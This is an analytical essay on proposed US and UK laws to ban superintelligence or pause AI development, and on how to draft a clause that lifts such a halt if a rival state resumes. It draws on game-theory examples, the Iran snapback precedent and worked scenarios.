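Two bills before the US Congress would halt some AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the broader one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it in full on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

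### What the bills provide

The act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would also pause work on advanced AI short of that level until a new federal department had set safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

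The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hold back its development abroad. Neither their summary nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) includes a provision for lifting the ban or the pause if another country resumes development.

Anyone adding such a provision would have to be careful with the bill's definitions. The bill also bans any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. If a suspension clause applied the same definition to foreign states,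 any foreign laboratory with a comparable model could trigger it on the day the law took effect.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. This condition would be even harder to apply abroad, because the work happens inside a laboratory and need not involve a large new building or a public release.

Sanders had already introduced a narrower bill on 25 March, according to the U.S. Senate record (2026). It would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* keeps the moratorium in place until later legislation "expressly terminates" it. Under that wording, only a new act of Congress could lift the moratorium, whatever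 a foreign state did.

Britain also has a bill (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced and the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Sanders and Casar bill is also unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

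The American sponsors respond to the fear of foreign competition by trying to slow competitors down. The data centre moratorium would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A suspension clause responds to the same fear by letting domestic laboratories restart. Export bans avoid the risk of a restart, but they do little about a rival that already has the chips.

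### Leaders who would pause if others did

Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supported an attempt to slow down, on condition that other countries joined in. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted Amodei and paraphrased Hassabis in support of the data centre moratorium, although it would bind American companies whatever other countries did.

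Both men were talking about how a pause might begin. Their reasoning suggests that they would also want a way out if another country later resumed, but neither said so. A company also risks little by supporting a pause if it doubts that the others will ever agree to one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that in a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum, both leaders favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

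The companies had also promised to pause or delay their work if the technology outran their own safeguards. OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

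### What a clause would gain and risk

The case for a suspension clause is that a government may refuse to halt AI development without one. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this will not accept a law that keeps its laboratories idle while a rival trains new models.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that all of them hold back, and races only if it expects others to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it knew the other was holding back. The table uses invented values to show country A's preferences in a trust dilemma.

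| | B halts | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halts | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that B keeps its halt. Halting is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should halt only if p is above 50 per cent. Now suppose a suspension clause lets A restart in time to get 1 instead of 0 in 80 per cent of defections. Halting is then worth 4p + 0.8 × (1 − p), which is better than racing once p is above about 17 per cent, so the clause makes the halt acceptable to a much more suspicious government.

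But A may also release itself by mistake. Suppose it does so 5 per cent of the time when B is complying, and that both countries then race, which leaves A 3 units worse off. If A is 90 per cent sure that B will comply, it gains 0.08 units on average from the clause's protection and loses 0.135 from mistaken releases, so it would do better without the clause. The clause is most useful for persuading a distrustful state to halt, and may do more harm than good once the two sides trust each other.

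That calculation covers only honest mistakes. A government and its companies may also look for an excuse to resume. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition that would relax the limits, "irrespective of the intent behind it". A false declaration could also have permanent results, because researchers who resumed work would keep what they learned, as Iran's engineers did with their centrifuges.

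Some supporters of a halt think it should hold whatever other countries do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. They also required strong public support, but did not list a rival's conduct as a reason to lift the prohibition. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the guide to the moratorium bill, includes their statement. Some employees of the leading laboratories have also endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

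Their view changes one number in the table. If racing together is worth −1 to A, because either country might lose control of what it builds, A does better to halt even when B races. The suspension clause could then only make A worse off. Katzke and Futerman support a low number by arguing that a race could provoke a war between great powers, raise the risk of losing control of the system, and dangerously concentrate power within the winning state. But their model also assumes that a state without superintelligence would be at a decisive military disadvantage, and they recommend that states verify each other's restraint, which is different from halting alone.

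In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, writes that he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban". An exit that depends on other states' conduct might make a long halt more acceptable to people who share that view, but it would not persuade those who think a second country in the race only adds to the danger.

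### Which states and which acts should count

None of the earlier cases involved a halt on AI, so the drafting lessons here are drawn by analogy. India's nuclear tests in 1998 lifted an American ban on nuclear testing because Congress had written the ban to end if any foreign state tested. An AI halt law could avoid this by naming the states whose conduct can suspend the halt.

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries, and recommends a right of withdrawal largely because a state outside the agreement might have a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. If no such state existed, Finke would leave the right out. A suspension clause that listed only the parties to an agreement would therefore miss the danger that concerns Finke. A better list would name every state with enough chips to overtake the country that halted, whether or not that state had promised anything,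 and would let the legislature add others later. Progress by a state that had made no promise would not be a defection, but it could still be a reason to lift the halt.

The trigger for the clause should be something the other state has done. In 2017 Trump refused to certify the Iran deal without having to prove a breach, because Congress had also asked him to judge whether the deal was proportionate. Similarly, a clause that let a president lift an AI halt whenever it "no longer served the national interest" would depend very little on the rival's conduct. The law should separately list narrower grounds: repeal of the other state's halt law, a training run above a fixed size, and a large undeclared data centre.

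### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Under Resolution 2231, a participant's belief was enough to start the snapback. A halt law could instead require a finding from a panel of scientists before the president could suspend the halt. The Iran case suggests that an opponent might disable such a panel by blocking appointments. The UN's experts never went back to work because Council members could not agree on whom to appoint. Members of an AI panel should therefore stay in office until their successors arrive. If the panel still had too few members to decide, the law would need a default, and keeping the halt is safer because a legislature can lift it later.

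The panel would also need evidence. Without inspections, an American panel would depend mostly on American intelligence agencies, which work for the president. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported.

The American charge that China tested a nuclear weapon in 2020 shows why the standard of proof matters. The public evidence left the charge possible but unproven, so it might have met a legal standard of "credible evidence". The threshold formula gives a required probability of 75 per cent if a false declaration does three times as much harm as a missed defection. Even a rough number in the law would help, since one member might otherwise take "credible" to mean 30 per cent and another 90.

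The accused state should receive the allegation in writing and have a fixed period to answer. Iran and the Europeans argued for years about whether Iran's complaint of May 2018 had started the deal's dispute procedure. An AI law could prevent a similar argument by starting the period when the panel sends its letter, whether or not the accused state accepts the letter.

### Four months' notice

The waiting period before a release must be long enough to correct a mistake and short enough that a real defector does not gain too much. The thirty-day period in Iran's snapback ran out before anyone could test the inspection agreement that Iran made with the IAEA on the twelfth day. That suggests a longer period for AI, although inspecting a data centre may take less time than accounting for missing uranium.

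Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice if extraordinary events lead it to withdraw early from an agreement limiting AI training. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build. Members should be able to leave the agreement and stay ahead before that state finishes. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods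 in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so around seven in ten require longer notice.

This reasoning fits a state that still has to build data centres, but it fits China much less well, because China already has them and could resume training in one the same day.

The gap between the leading developers matters more in that case. During a halt the leader stops advancing, so a rival that resumes in secret can catch up. If the rival moves as fast as the leader did before the halt, it catches up in a time equal to the original gap. Detection and the notice period must together take less time than that for the leader to stay ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves three months for detection. Laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. If it were only three months, the rival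 would catch up before the notice period ended, even if somebody detected the work on the first day.

Four months is therefore a compromise. A shorter period would protect a narrow lead but leave less time to discover a false alarm. Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events low on how accurately it tracks the danger from AI and on how easily others can verify the reason, and high only on preserving national sovereignty. Such withdrawals also cause disputes, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a notice period can sometimes give a state time to reconsider, as in 1993, when North Korea announced its withdrawal and reversed the decision before the period ended.

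### How much to release, and for how long

The Iran snapback restored every old sanction at once, and the Europeans waited six years after Iran's first breaches before using it. An AI clause could instead allow training only up to the level the other state had reached. This limit would reduce the harm from a false declaration and give the other state less reason to fear that one violation would set off an unlimited race.

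The clause should also say how the halt resumes after a suspension. The 1992 nuclear testing law did not, so India's tests in 1998 lifted its ban permanently. An AI law should instead suspend the halt for a fixed period and require a new finding to extend the suspension. The analogy with nuclear testing is weaker than it seems, because no American laboratory was waiting to test in 1998. AI companies, however, would use a six-month suspension to hire staff, sign contracts and start training runs, and would then lobby to continue.

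Drafters can easily overlook the clause's end date. The Iran snapback was due to expire before the enrichment limits it enforced, which encouraged the Europeans to use it while they could. An AI law with the same mismatch would encourage a rush of accusations before the deadline. The simplest solution is to make the clause last exactly as long as the halt. A government would then gain little from a late accusation, because its laboratories would soon be free to resume development anyway.

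Finke points out that with any fixed end date, developers who are confident that nobody will renew the limits can spend the final months preparing to expand. A halt without an end date avoids this problem, but it also makes the suspension clause permanent, so the legislature should review the clause from time to time.

### A sample clause

The following clause applies these choices to an American law. Its training limit of 10^24 operations comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and its 120-day period roughly matches Finke's four months. The other numbers are illustrative.

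1. The President may suspend the halt only if the Review Panel finds that a state named in the annex has resumed AI development.
2. A named state has resumed development if its government has repealed its own halt law or stopped enforcing it. It has also resumed if its government has carried out or knowingly allowed a training run above 10^24 operations, or an undeclared data centre with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips.
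3. At least five of the panel's seven members must consider the resumption at least 75 per cent likely, on evidence from two sources that did not rely on each other.
4. The panel may open a case itself or at the President's request. It sends the accused state the allegation and a summary of the evidence, and the state has 30 days to answer. The panel closes the case if the state stops the activity, deletes any resulting model and lets inspectors confirm that it has done so.
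5. The panel decides within 60 days of sending the allegation. A suspension may begin no earlier than day 120.
6. During a suspension, laboratories may carry out training runs no larger than the panel's estimate of the largest run that the accused state could have completed since it resumed.
7. The halt returns after 180 days, or earlier if the panel finds that the accused state has stopped. A further suspension requires a new finding.
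8. This section ends when the halt ends. Congress reviews both every five years.

The clause permits a suspension but does not require one, so a president who thought restarting AI development would only make matters worse could keep the halt in place.

### A suspicious new data centre

Suppose satellite pictures show an undeclared building in country B with enough cooling for about 30 megawatts of hardware, or roughly 30,000 H100 chips. The panel sends its allegation, and B replies that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. If B lets inspectors in and they find mining machines, the panel closes the case within weeks, and the clause has prevented a false declaration of defection.

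If B refuses inspection, the panel has a harder decision. On the earlier invented figures, defection is about 46 per cent likely after a single alarm. A refusal is further evidence of defection, but an innocent state may also refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. If guilty states refuse 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 30 per cent, the refusal raises the probability to about 72 per cent, just below the threshold. The panel also has only one source that points to AI chips, so the halt stays in place even though B has probably defected.

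The delay could matter a great deal, because 30,000 H100s at full use could perform 10^24 operations in a little over nine hours. By day 120, the earliest date on which American laboratories could restart, the site could have completed a run about 300 times that size. A lower standard of proof would catch B more often, but it would also let the laboratories restart more often because of a false alarm, such as a cryptocurrency mine mistaken for a training site.

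### A credible whistleblower

Suppose an engineer escapes from B with computer logs. The logs show that a government laboratory trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations in a declared data centre, while telling inspectors that the chips were answering users' questions. Each member of the panel thinks the engineer's story is 80 per cent likely to be true.

They still cannot make a finding, because the clause requires a second independent source. If inspectors had been recording the building's data traffic, they could check the engineer's account against that record. Without one, the panel might wait months for a second source and find none.

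Congress could waive the two-source rule when the evidence comes from a person with direct knowledge. But then a company that wanted the halt lifted could try to find, pay or invent that person. Keeping the rule protects against the effort Finke expects from businesses, but it also means ignoring some honest witnesses.

B has a right to answer the accusation, but its government could probably identify the engineer from even a short summary of the logs, since few people would have had access to them. It could then arrest relatives or colleagues who might have supported the story. The panel could make the summary vaguer, but B could fairly complain if it could not tell what it was accused of doing.

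### An admitted accidental overrun

The clause handles this case best. A private laboratory in B underestimates the size of a training run, which reaches 1.2 × 10^24 operations in a declared data centre. B's government discovers the excess, reports it, stops the run and orders the laboratory to delete the model. The government neither carried out the run nor knowingly allowed it, so, under paragraph 2, B has not resumed development.

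An American official might reply that B knew all along. The laboratory's advance filings could not prove what officials in B were thinking, but they would show whether its estimate was plausible.

The weak point is the deletion, because inspectors can watch an operator erase a file but cannot be sure that nobody copied it first. B could also admit one "accident" after another and gain some experience from each. A limit on how often the panel may close a case this way would help, though it would eventually punish a state that really had been unlucky or careless. Without a limit, a government could cheat on purpose and, if the panel accused it, stop and claim to have deleted the model.

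### An accusation by a government that wants to resume

Finally, suppose the American president, who campaigned against the halt, accuses B of running a secret programme and gives the panel an intelligence agency's assessment. Under the sample clause, at least five panel members must agree, and a second agency reading the same satellite pictures does not count as a second source.

This would stop a crude pretext but do less against a careful one, because the president controls what the agencies send to the panel. The agencies could pass on every suspicious report and withhold the ones that point the other way. Both reports that reached the panel might be accurate and independent and still give a false overall picture. Congress could give the panel its own staff and access to the agencies' files, but a president might refuse access on security grounds.

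The worst failure can occur if B's law has a matching clause. Suppose the American panel wrongly finds that B has defected, and the president lifts the halt. The United States has then stopped enforcing its own halt, so B's law allows B to resume training. When the first 180 days run out, the panel has excellent evidence that B is training large models and can truthfully make a new finding, even though B resumed because of the first, false one.

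Iran complained of something similar when the Europeans treated its reduced compliance as a new breach. The American clause could exclude anything B did in response to the American suspension. The United States would then have to halt again after 180 days while B was still training, and no president is likely to accept that. The two countries would be better protected if they agreed in advance that neither would resume until both panels had examined the first accusation. But that would let B's panel delay the American response to a real defection.

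A president could also end the halt without the panel's approval, just as Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 without a formal finding that Iran had broken it. The president could stop prosecuting laboratories or persuade Congress to repeal the law. B would then see the laboratories restart, but it would know that the panel had not found it guilty.
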